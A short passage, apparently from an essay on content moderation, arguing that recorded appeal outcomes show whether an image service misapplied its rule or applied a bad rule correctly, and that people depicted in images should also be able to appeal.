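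Appeals can provide some evidence about the rule itself if reviewers record why they changed a decision. Sometimes the service will have misapplied its rule, for example by confusing the actor with a novelist of the same name, and better software may help. Other times it will have applied the rule correctly and still treated somebody badly. If many successful appeals are of this second kind, the company should change the rule, because more accurate software would only produce the same bad result more reliably. Reviewers will hear about these cases only if the people depicted can appeal too, since a user who got the picture he wanted has no reason to complain.
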